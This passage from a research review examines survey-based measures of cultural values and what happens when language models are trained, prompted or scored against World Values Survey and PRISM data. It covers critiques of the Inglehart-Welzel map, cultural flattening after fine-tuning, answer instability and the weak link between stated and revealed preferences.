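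The finding makes Inglehart's successful forecast harder to interpret, because random answers would also produce equal numbers of materialists and postmaterialists. But random answers wouldn't produce a difference between young and old unless the young answered more randomly.

Another test used a Rasch model, in which a person's chance of choosing an item depends only on how postmaterialist the person is and how easy the item is to choose. *Global attitude measurement* (1998) applied it to the World Values Survey's postmaterialism scale and found that the answers reflected more than one trait. Some items were also biased, even after controlling for gender, education, age and country. It isn't surprising that one trait is too few, since stable prices are an economic goal and order is a matter of authority, and plenty of people want one much more than the other.

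Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, replied that Davis and Davenport had misjudged how answers to a ranking question should be related. The point is reasonable, because a woman who cares most about order has only one materialist goal left for her second choice, and if prices are stable she may see no reason to pick it. Inglehart and Abramson also reported that the index strongly predicts other attitudes, which contradicts Davis and Davenport.

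Inglehart and Abramson were also answering a critique from Harold Clarke and colleagues, who attributed the rise of postmaterialism to falling inflation and rising unemployment. The list of goals includes prices but not jobs, so people who stop worrying about inflation and start worrying about unemployment can't choose a goal that reflects their new worry, and may look postmaterialist by default. Inglehart and Abramson accepted that inflation affects the answers, but still found a substantial shift towards postmaterialism after controlling for it, and found that rising unemployment worked against the shift.

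The index therefore probably reflects both a real change in national averages and people's reactions to current prices, but it is a poor measure of any one person's values.

### Do values produce democracy, or follow it?

Countries with stronger self-expression values are usually more democratic. Inglehart and Welzel conclude that the values mainly produce the democracy. Their critics argue that living under democracy for a long time produces the values, or that something else produces both.

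The argument began with how to measure democracy. Inglehart and Welzel prefer "effective democracy", which multiplies a country's score for political rights and civil liberties by a score for honest government. Suppose two countries both score 0.9 for rights, but one scores 0.9 for honesty and the other 0.3. Their effective democracy scores are 0.81 and 0.27. If self-expression values correlate with honest government but not with free elections, they will still correlate with effective democracy.

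Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell objected that including corruption in a measure of democracy confuses democracy with its quality. In reply, *Emancipative values and democracy* (2006) argues that including it shows meaningful differences between democracies, and rights on paper are indeed worth less where officials take bribes. But in *Democracy without Democratic Values*, Teorell and Hadenius (2006) found that the evidence for an effect of values disappeared when they used a measure of democracy that didn't depend on corruption, and also when they controlled for a broader index of modernization.

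Dahlum and Knutsen reached the same conclusion in a later and larger test, *Democracy by demand*. They first repeated Inglehart and Welzel's models, then changed them step by step. The table shows how strongly self-expression values predicted each measure of democracy. The t-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and it usually has to be at least about 2 for the effect to count as significant.

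| Test | Effective democracy | Freedom House rights score |
|---|---|---|
| Inglehart and Welzel's models repeated | Significant at 0.1% | Significant only at 10% |
| More controls at once | Significant at 5% | t = 1.44 |
| Same, with missing data estimated (92 countries) | t = 1.14 | t = 0.16 |
| Many years per country, most controls | t = 3.49 | t = 0.64 |
| Only changes within each country | t = 0.61 | t = 0.21 |
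| Same, also allowing for democracy's effect on values | t = 0.97 | t = −0.15 |

The tests in the last two rows come closest to checking whether values produce democracy. If they do, a country should become more democratic after its people's values change. Comparing a country with itself over time also rules out permanent features, such as its religious history, that might have shaped both its values and its government. When Dahlum and Knutsen added the map's cultural zones to the model with a t-value of 3.49, the estimated effect fell from 0.32 to 0.15, which suggests that neighbouring countries share both values and types of government for other reasons.

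A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, changes in self-expression values and changes in democracy correlated at −0.25. South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia became much more democratic without a change in values. Values moved towards self-expression in Jordan and Russia, but neither became more democratic. Russia's shift also fits poorly with Inglehart and Welzel's claim that falling living standards prevented such changes in the former Soviet states.

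Dahlum and Knutsen did find an effect in the other direction, with people's self-expression values growing stronger the longer their country had been democratic. In 1959–60, about a decade after the Allies had imposed democracy on West Germany, only 19 percent of people there said that most people can be trusted. In 2013, 45 percent of Germans said so. But West Germany also grew rich in those decades, so Inglehart and Welzel could cite the same case as evidence for their theory.

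The World Values Survey covers a country every few years at most, so Dahlum and Knutsen had to estimate its values for the years in between, using related surveys and other information. Their method reproduced known values accurately, and nearly all the null results held when they ignored the extra uncertainty. Even so, their test may miss a real effect, because values change slowly and most of the data are estimates. The same kind of method had, however, detected effects on democracy of income and education, which also change slowly.

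Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse defended what they call the emancipatory theory of democracy in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization* (2016). The theory could explain the null results. It holds that rising values put pressure on an authoritarian regime until repression becomes too hard to sustain and the regime gives way. Values could therefore rise for decades with no visible effect, and democracy could then arrive in a year when values hardly moved. Dahlum and Knutsen mention one study that modelled this gap between values and institutions and supported the theory, but they point out that it estimated seven parameters from 133 observations in 45 countries.

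This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost any delay would fit it. For now, the evidence that long experience of democracy changes values is stronger than the evidence that values bring about democracy. Values may still matter in particular cases, but coups, defeat in war, deals between elites and foreign pressure have often mattered more.

### Axes, zones and names

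The map's shape also depends on choices that the data don't determine. Suppose a country scores 2 for self-expression and 0 for secular-rational values. If an analyst rotates both axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the same country scores about 1.4 on each. Together, the new axes account for as much variation as the old ones, and the distances between countries stay the same, but the axes need different names. The usual rotation makes the axes easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that historical change follows them.

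The official list puts acceptance of homosexuality and acceptance of abortion on different axes, but Welzel's later index combines them in "choice", its best-performing component. An analyst who started from "choice" might draw an axis of sexual freedom that runs diagonally across the map.

The results also depend on which questions are used. Inglehart and Welzel report that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty variables. With the standard map's ten questions, the two dimensions account for around 70 percent, probably in part because those ten fit the two axes especially well.

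The main defence of the cultural map is that the same axes keep emerging as more countries join the survey. This shows only that the result is stable if researchers keep making the same choices. Schwartz's similar grouping of countries is stronger evidence, but it supports the map's clusters more than its axes or their names.

No single rule defines the zones. Some are named after a religion, others after a region, and Protestant Europe after both. Inglehart and Welzel find that zones with different religious histories keep distinctive values even after they control for economic development, so the groupings aren't arbitrary, though other groupings might also pass that test.

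"Survival" is the most misleading of the names because it describes the theory's explanation for people's answers rather than the answers themselves. Of the five items on that axis, only the postmaterialist index is about economic or physical security. The others are about happiness, trust, petitions and homosexuality. A rich man who rejects homosexuality on religious grounds, distrusts strangers and never signs petitions would score towards the survival end even if he had never worried about his survival.

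### Closeness to the rich West

The oldest complaint about modernization theory is that it treats Western society as the end point for every country. According to the version popular in the United States after the Second World War, poor countries were poor because of their traditional values and institutions, and should replace them with modern ones. Critics called this blaming the victim. Dependency theorists argued instead that rich countries kept poor ones poor, and advised them to withdraw from world trade. Inglehart and Welzel answer that the countries least involved in world trade grew the least, while Taiwan and South Korea grew rich through exports and then became democracies.

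Inglehart and Welzel's version of modernization theory avoids some of the faults of older versions. In theirs, societies don't all have to become alike, and changes can reverse. The West also isn't at the top of both axes of the map. In the sixth wave of the survey, East Asian societies had the most secular-rational averages on four of the five questions for the traditional versus secular-rational axis.

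The complaint is stronger against the other axis, self-expression. Rich Western countries had the highest self-expression averages on four of the five questions, and Mexico had the highest on the fifth, happiness. The theory's vocabulary also implies approval. Inglehart and Welzel call the shift towards self-expression "human development", describe its result as a more "humanistic" society, and place postmaterialist aims among people's "higher goals".

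In *Democracy Misunderstood*, Welzel and Kirsch (2017) argue that democracy has wide support in undemocratic countries because most people there misunderstand it in ways that defy its "emancipatory core". Someone who thinks democracy means army rule is indeed mistaken on almost any definition. But people can also disagree about how much weight democracy should give to individual freedom, and a survey can't show which of them is wrong.

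There are good moral arguments for gender equality and free speech. Anyone who wants to rank societies by their support for them should make those arguments openly, because neither factor analysis nor a correlation with income can supply them.

### What this means for describing a user

Most of these disputes don't affect the map as a summary of how countries differ. Sweden's average answers are the same whether its values produced its democracy or the other way around, so the question doesn't matter for an audit that compares a model's answers with Sweden's.

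The axis names are riskier. A developer who prompts a model to serve a "survival-oriented" user may get advice about saving money and avoiding danger, because the word suggests those things, when the user only said that she distrusts strangers and has never signed a petition. This is another reason to give the model her survey answers instead.

Relying on the theory can also lead developers to explain a user's values by her country's history. Scarcity is a reasonable explanation for why most Russians chose a strong economy over a good democracy, since real incomes in the former Soviet states fell by more than half after 1990. But the Russian woman in the opening example gives more weight to democracy, even though she may have lived through the same collapse.

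Forecasts about a user's country are a poor guide to how her own values will change. Suppose 20 percent of a country's adults are postmaterialists, and over the next twenty years a third of them die and are replaced by young people of whom 50 percent are. The national share rises to 30 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. The socialization hypothesis says most value change happens this way. If Clarke and colleagues are right instead, people do change their answers, but in response to prices and jobs. Either way, a developer who adjusted every user's profile to follow the national trend would change the profiles of many people whose values had stayed the same.

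## What happens when models are trained, prompted or scored against survey answers?

Training a model on survey answers, or naming a country in its prompt, usually moves the model's answers closer to that country's average. Whether this helps the people who live there is much less clear, because researchers have almost always checked the results against more survey data instead of asking users. Training can also make a model give nearly everyone the same answer. Models' answers to survey questions depend so heavily on wording that small differences in their scores may mean nothing.

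### From a survey answer to a training example

Developers train chatbots on text, so they first have to convert survey answers, which are numbers on a scale, into text. *CultureLLM* (2024) describes an early method. Its developers automatically generated rewordings of WVS questions and paired each rewording with one culture's answer to the original question. They then fine-tuned a separate model for each culture, including Arabic and Turkish.

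Each model learned one answer per question, so it learned nothing about how much Arabic or Turkish speakers disagree with one another. The tests covered tasks such as detecting hate speech and offensive language. These tasks are useful, but they don't show whether a model gives Arabic speakers the advice they want.

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) used a similar design in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*. They had a language model reword each of 94 WVS questions 20 times, and treated the median of a group's answers as the correct answer. They trained on 1,500 of the rewordings and tested on the other 380, which came from different questions. The test, which involved no users, therefore measured whether a model could predict the group's median answer to a question it had not seen.

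Their main concern is privacy. They showed that someone with access to a model trained on regional averages could often work out which region a set of answers came from. The protection that worked best in their tests replaces some of the training answers at random. It keeps each correct answer with this probability, where K is the number of options and a lower ε gives more privacy:

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

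With four options, an ε of 1 leaves 48 percent of the answers unchanged, and an ε of 9 leaves nearly all of them unchanged. But taking the median has already removed most of the differences between respondents. One question asks how often journalists cover elections fairly. If 51 percent of a group said "very often" and 49 percent said "not at all often", the median would be "very often", and the model would learn nothing about the 49 percent who disagreed.

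The *PLURAL* dataset keeps more of what individuals said. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built it from individual answers in the joint file of the European Values Study and the WVS. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. They chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the population in sex, age and education. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply that fits the respondent's answers, and a plausible reply that conflicts with them. For example, the answers of a man who puts family before work might become a question about a job offer in a distant city, with one reply advising him to stay and another advising him to go.

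The result is about 500,000 examples, and the rewriting preserved most of the differences between countries. A simple program choosing among five countries could identify a respondent's country 89 percent of the time from the original answers and 78 percent of the time from the synthetic replies.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. This step again loses most of the differences between individuals. Two Indians with opposite views of divorce produce conflicting training examples, and unless the request reveals which of them is asking, the model can learn only which view is more common.

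The first test used GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. The trained models replied to 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the replies on GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as assertiveness. Training reduced the average distance from a country's GLOBE scores by 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the distance by 1 to 6 percent, which could be chance. This is good evidence that the trained models learned something general about each country, since GLOBE is a different survey of different people.

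A closer match isn't always an improvement. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the dataset includes replies defending that view. On average, the trained models barely moved towards the countries' scores on gender equality, perhaps because of the original model's safety training.

In the second test, Agarwal and colleagues showed 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies. When a pair set the trained model against the original, the estimated chance of choosing the trained model's reply was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not clearly better than chance. But evaluators were asked which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which they would want themselves. An Indian woman could rightly call a reply typical of India and still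 find it useless. The researchers chose this question because their evaluators were younger and more often male than the population, and because they think of culture as a property of populations, as Akaliyski and Welzel do. The question suits their claim, which is about countries. They also used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker for everyday requests.

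### Training towards a single answer

The five countries in that experiment are far apart on GLOBE's dimensions, but the five trained models kept only about 18 percent of that variation. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the model to imitate replies instead of preferring one to another, it kept 30 percent. The dataset contained more information about national differences than either method passed on to the models.

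Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured this kind of loss directly in *Aligned but Flattened*. They had six open models answer 31 questions as WVS respondents from 14 countries, before and after fine-tuning on the answers of 20 other respondents per country. They scored the similarity of any two answers on an ordered scale with Wightman and colleagues' formula for agreement.

For questions with unordered options, the similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. "Alignment" is the average similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it is simulating. "Diversity" is the average dissimilarity between its answers when it simulates people from different countries. The researchers put both on a scale from 0 to 100.

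Fine-tuning improved every model's alignment by about 2 to 12 points, but diversity fell from between 18 and 31 to between 0.5 and 11, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. The trained models used between one and two different options per question on average, while people used 3.6.

Part of this follows from scoring a model against one person at a time. If 83 percent of Russians choose a strong economy and 17 percent choose a good democracy, a model that gives the two answers in those proportions would agree with a randomly chosen Russian 72 percent of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). A model that always answers "strong economy" would agree 83 percent of the time. The model that never gives the minority's answer therefore scores higher, even though it represents Russia less accurately.

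The human figure of 37.9 also exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it includes disagreement between individuals that would exist even if every country had the same spread of opinion. A model that correctly gave each country's most common answer would still fall short of 37.9.

These two points don't explain everything. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models gave the answer "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models converged on this answer because it is close to what most people said. By their own measure, however, always giving that answer would score about 74 on this question, and always giving "trust somewhat" would score about 80, so the models had not found the best single answer. For one Nigerian profile, training lowered alignment in every model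 family, in the worst case from 52 to 38.

The most common answer in a user's country is the best guess at her view if a developer knows nothing else about her. But these models also received each person's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and still gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Training a model on the people whose answers it matches worst may only shift the worst mismatch to other people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests this with one WVS question, on the importance of God, and 63 profiles of people in the United States, Slovakia and China. The researchers found the five profiles whose answers a model matched worst, then trained the model on those people's answers to other questions. For Bielik, a Polish model, this reduced the mismatch by 17 percent, and the match improved for all five profiles. But the five worst-matched profiles were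 American before training and elderly Chinese afterwards.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the WVS alone can make cultures look more alike and interfere with a model's factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of everyday situations made the trained models more distinct, though the results varied. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also links fine-tuning on survey answers to the loss of differences between cultures. Much of this evidence comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may keep more variety.

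### What a country's name adds to a prompt

Instead of training a model, a developer can tell it where the user lives. The most thorough test of this approach is Wang (2026), *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. "Silicon sampling" means using language models to simulate survey respondents.

Wang used the answers of 685 people from each of 30 countries to 42 European Social Survey questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, politics and well-being. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were given a description of each person and either answered as that person or predicted their answer. The full description included 20 facts, such as age, education, income and political leaning.

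Two correlations measured success. The first compared the simulated and real averages for a question across the 30 countries. The second compared simulated and real answers among people in the same country. A model could do well on the first by predicting which countries trust their police, but to do well on the second it would have to predict which people within a country, such as Finland, trust the police.

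On the first measure, nearly all the improvement came from the country's name. Given only a person's sex, age and year of birth, Qwen had a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. Further details did not consistently raise the correlation, and political or economic ones lowered it. When Wang gave every respondent the wrong country, the match with their real countries was worse than with no country named, so the particular name affected the model's answers.

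The models failed on the second measure. The median correlation was never above 0.028, so the simulated answers accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation among people in the same country. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the descriptions contained information that the language models didn't use. But even 0.21 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variation, so facts like these would be a weak guide to one person's answers. When Wang repeated a run, 95 percent of the variation in Qwen's answers for people in the same country turned out to be random.

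Wang then compared Qwen with a simple method that uses no AI and estimates a country's average from its neighbours' averages. With full descriptions of the respondents, Qwen's typical error was 18 percent of the length of the scale, while the neighbour method's was under 6 percent. The neighbour method also ranked the countries about as well as the best prompt did. A researcher with no data for one European country would get a better estimate by averaging the countries around it than by using either of these models.

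Some of the errors came from the format of the questions. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, with the worst correlation, −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On most of these 11 questions, a lower number meant more of what was being asked about, but the prompt gave only a range such as 1 to 5 without saying what the numbers meant. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words, the country's name helped on eight of the ten such questions in a follow-up test. The labels also raised the median correlation among individuals from 0.010 to 0.079, so the format was partly responsible for that low correlation too.

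Wang's prompts were all in English, and both models are small. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested much larger ones: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, and the researchers compared the estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people.

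All four models underestimated the differences between societies, on average by more than half. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey results across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. It was higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in the first two. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model captured the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. The survey covered norms, not values, and most of its respondents were students. Still, the results suggest that larger models could not yet describe countries accurately, let alone the individuals in them.

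### Addressing a Russian, playing one and predicting one

The way a prompt mentions a country affects the model's answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models on 101 WVS questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. The first prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The second added "I am from Russia" (or another country), the third "Answer as if you are from Russia", and the fourth "How do you think someone from Russia would answer?"

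They took each model's answer to the plain English question as its starting point, and measured how much closer a prompt brought it to people's real answers:

gain = distance before − distance after

A distance of 1 is the full length of the answer scale. Negative gains mean that the prompt moved the model further away.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
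|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The distances before prompting were between 0.31 and 0.37, so the best prompts closed about a fifth of the gap. A single answer can't close it completely. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from the public.

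When models were compared with whole countries, asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four. For individuals, Wang found no detectable difference between having Qwen play a person and having it predict one. The country-level gains were largest for religion and smallest for trust in institutions and some questions about democracy. They were large for Jordan, Egypt and India but small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where predicting moved Qwen further from the public. Like the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study, these models seem to capture well-known contrasts better than subtle ones.

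Of the prompts, "I am from Russia" is the most like ordinary conversation, where a user might mention her country in passing. It changed the models' answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on average but brought them at most 0.04 closer to the public's. A chatbot should use her country when she asks about taxes or public holidays, but it has much less reason to change what it says about democracy, since she hasn't asked for a different answer. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should.

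A prediction can be useful if the chatbot presents it as one. The Russian woman from the opening example might ask how most Russians would react to her essay so that she can prepare for their objections. The chatbot could answer without assuming that she agrees with them.

### How steady are a model's answers?

Scoring a model against a survey makes sense only if the model's answers are reasonably stable. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this for 12 models on the ten questions behind the cultural map. For each model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

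NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much a model's answer varies across ten runs of the same prompt. σ_prompt measures how much the answer varies across 30 versions of the instructions, written in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. σ_culture measures how far apart the 12 models' average answers are. If the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

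The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable model-question pairs and reached as high as 5.56. The abortion question was the least reliable. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

Separately, two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B never answered those about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, never answered the one about national pride. Safety training may make models most likely to refuse the questions that separate countries most clearly.

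The threshold of 1 is strict. Suppose σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.4 and σ_culture is 0.6. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.17, which fails. Statisticians usually combine independent sources of noise by adding their squares, which gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.83, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad added σ_seed and σ_prompt directly to get an upper limit on the noise. The ratio also describes single answers, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise.

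More importantly, the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, a little noise would push the ratio above 1 even if every model were far from Jordan. The study therefore casts more doubt on the models' precise positions than on their broad ones. All ten models the researchers could place were on the self-expression side of the map, as Tao and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models. But Tao and colleagues' distance of 0.20 units between GPT-4o and Finland is much less secure, because they varied how they described the respondent but not the tone.

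Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had earlier found similar instability in five leading models of the time (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025). They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 of the scale, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data.

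Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had to choose between lives in two countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. A researcher who tried only one format could therefore report either strong national bias or none, depending on the format.

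Finally, they prompted the models to answer like people from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. So people in other countries were better stand-ins for a country than the models were, and Wang found the same with neighbouring countries. Part of the gap is probably an artefact, because national averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale, while a model picks a single option, which can easily be at one end. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

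### What a close match is worth to one user

When people in a country mostly agree, a large and stable mismatch between their answers and a model's can be a useful warning. In Yemen, the average answer on the importance of God is 9.87 out of 10. If a model consistently answered 3, it would disagree with nearly every Yemeni, and its developer would have good reason to check how it handles their questions about religion.

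A close match to a country's averages is less informative. Wang checked whether Qwen predicted individuals best in the countries whose averages it reproduced best. The correlation between the two was −0.21, which isn't clearly different from zero. Qwen matched Switzerland's averages much better than Israel's (0.91 against 0.75), but it predicted individual Israelis slightly better than individual Swiss (0.077 against 0.014). Both individual figures are tiny, so a developer couldn't have learned much about a particular user from either match.

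A match on some subjects may not extend to others, so a model that matches Russians on religion may be far from them on democracy. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, then compared the groups with those based on all six. The two groupings agreed little better than chance, for both people's and models' answers.

Even a perfect match on every question would not show that a model helps its users. To test that directly, researchers could give Russians two versions of a chatbot to use for their own tasks, one matched to Russian survey answers and one not, without telling them which was which. They would then compare the preferences of people who hold the majority view with those of people who don't. In a random sample of 500 Russians, about 85 would share the woman's view of democracy, enough to estimate the percentage of them who prefer the matched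 version, give or take about 11 percentage points.

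## Can people's own statements and choices replace the survey?

People's own statements and choices can replace the survey for some purposes, but developers can't yet rely on them to identify one user's values. Their advantage is that they come from the person the model serves. But what people say they want from an AI only partly matches the answers they rate highly, and developers can learn little from a few conversations about how one person's tastes differ from other people's.

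A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their ratings or choices imply they want. Most collections of human feedback contain only ratings. Much of the evidence on how stated and revealed preferences relate comes from PRISM, a dataset that has both for the same people.

### What PRISM recorded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries, conducted in late 2023. Participants wrote short accounts of their own values and of how an AI should behave. They also used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was for an AI's answers to be factual, safe or creative, among other qualities.

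Most participants then had about six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something related to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After continuing the conversation with the highest-rated model, participants rated its first answer on the same qualities and said how much each quality had affected their choice.

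Nearly all participants wanted factual, well-written and helpful answers, and their slider ratings for these qualities averaged almost 90. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values or culture. These ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and roughly followed a bell curve, so more than 40 percent of participants probably gave a rating below the midpoint. A developer could know the values of a user in that group perfectly, from a survey or any other source, and still be wrong to build answers around them.

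Participants also disagreed about the models. In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45 percent of the time against three others picked at random. Ratings differed even among people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

PRISM can't replace the WVS as a description of countries because its participants were paid online workers, disproportionately White, Western and educated. One Llama model fell seven places in the ranking among PRISM's participants from Asia, but there were only 60 of them. Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

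### What people say they want and what they reward

The sliders correlated only weakly with the qualities that people later gave as reasons for their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, investigated how people's stated priorities relate to what they reward. They used 29,347 answers rated by the 1,396 participants who went on to have conversations, and compared only answers to the same message from the same person. In simplified form, their model is:

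rating = conversation average + Σ (β_k + γ_k · S_k) · x_k + noise

- x_k is how much of feature k an answer has, compared with the other answers in the conversation.
- β_k is the average weight of that feature, in rating points per standard deviation.
- S_k is how important the participant said the matching quality was, relative to the other qualities.
- γ_k is the link between the two. If it is positive, people who say they care more about a quality also reward it more.

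The researchers first measured the qualities from the text of the answers. They counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and cautionary phrases for "safe". The average γ across seven such measures was 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero.

They then measured the same qualities by how other participants had perceived each model, and the average γ rose to 0.93. People who put safety first, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others had found safe. When they paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average γ was −0.06, so the match didn't come just from a general liking for good models.

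Stated priorities therefore carry information, but it is hard for a developer to use. Other people's perceptions describe a whole model, so they could help a developer choose a model for a user, but not decide how that model should write its next answer. In these perceptions, models that scored well on one quality also usually scored well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92.

The text measures did show what people reward on average.

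| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's account of their values | +0.83 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

The sliders did not cover length, lists or refusals. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who says she wants facts may favor an answer because it is long, believing that she chose it for its facts.

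An answer's similarity to a person's own values had only a small effect, which disappeared later in the conversation, when both answers came from the same model. This is only weak evidence that people don't care whether an AI shares their values, because the measure compares the general meaning of two texts. An answer attacking abortion and one defending it could both resemble a description of someone's values that mentions abortion.

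Specific requests were more useful than the sliders. After each conversation, participants wrote what they would have changed. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The link held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. They estimated that asking for shorter answers in all of one's other conversations was associated with a drop of about six points in the weight on length, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The relative priorities people set with the sliders did not predict that weight. The method for detecting requests was crude. It caught only about a fifth of the requests about length, and roughly a quarter of those it flagged were mistakes.

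If the same holds for values, the Russian woman from the opening example would help a chatbot more by asking it to argue her side and then give the best objection than by telling it she cares about democracy. But Chen and colleagues tested only requests about length and formatting, and the result for formatting was uncertain.

### How much personal information improves a prediction

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher, in conversations they had set aside. A simple model trained on everyone's ratings predicted 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of information to this model.

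| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Person's feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Person's account of how an AI should behave | +0.06 |
| Person's own weights on each text feature | −0.02 |
| Person's account of their values | −0.03 |
| Person's sliders, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographic facts and experience with AI | −0.55 |
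| No personal information, but a more flexible model | +1.11 |

The best personal information corrected 13 of every 10,000 predictions, while a better model of what people in general like, with no personal information, corrected 111. Demographic facts made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns that didn't hold for new people.

### Four models, two years later

A prediction test can miss benefits that people would notice when using a chatbot. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025 to talk to models adapted to them. The 530 who returned compared four models without knowing which was which.

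The base model was the small Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on the pooled PRISM ratings. They fine-tuned another copy the same way, but also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's ratings and placed it before each of that person's messages. The fourth model had no extra training. Its prompt contained demographic facts about the participant, either alone or with a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations.

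| Model | Chosen as best opening answer | Rating compared with base (100-point scale) | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personal prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The prices are what participants said they would pay, not what they paid. Pooled ratings alone produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal code added a statistically significant 1.46 points but made no clear difference to which model people ranked first after a full conversation.

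The personal prompt did worse than no personal information, in large part because the answers were shorter. Its average rating was 52 when it contained only demographic facts and 59 when it included the summary. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than these models and may make better use of a description. Still, the result is a reason for developers to be cautious about trying to serve users by putting their nationality in a prompt.

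### Do people differ little, or is there too little data?

The personal gains may be this small because people want much the same things from a chatbot, or because a handful of conversations is too little to show how they differ.

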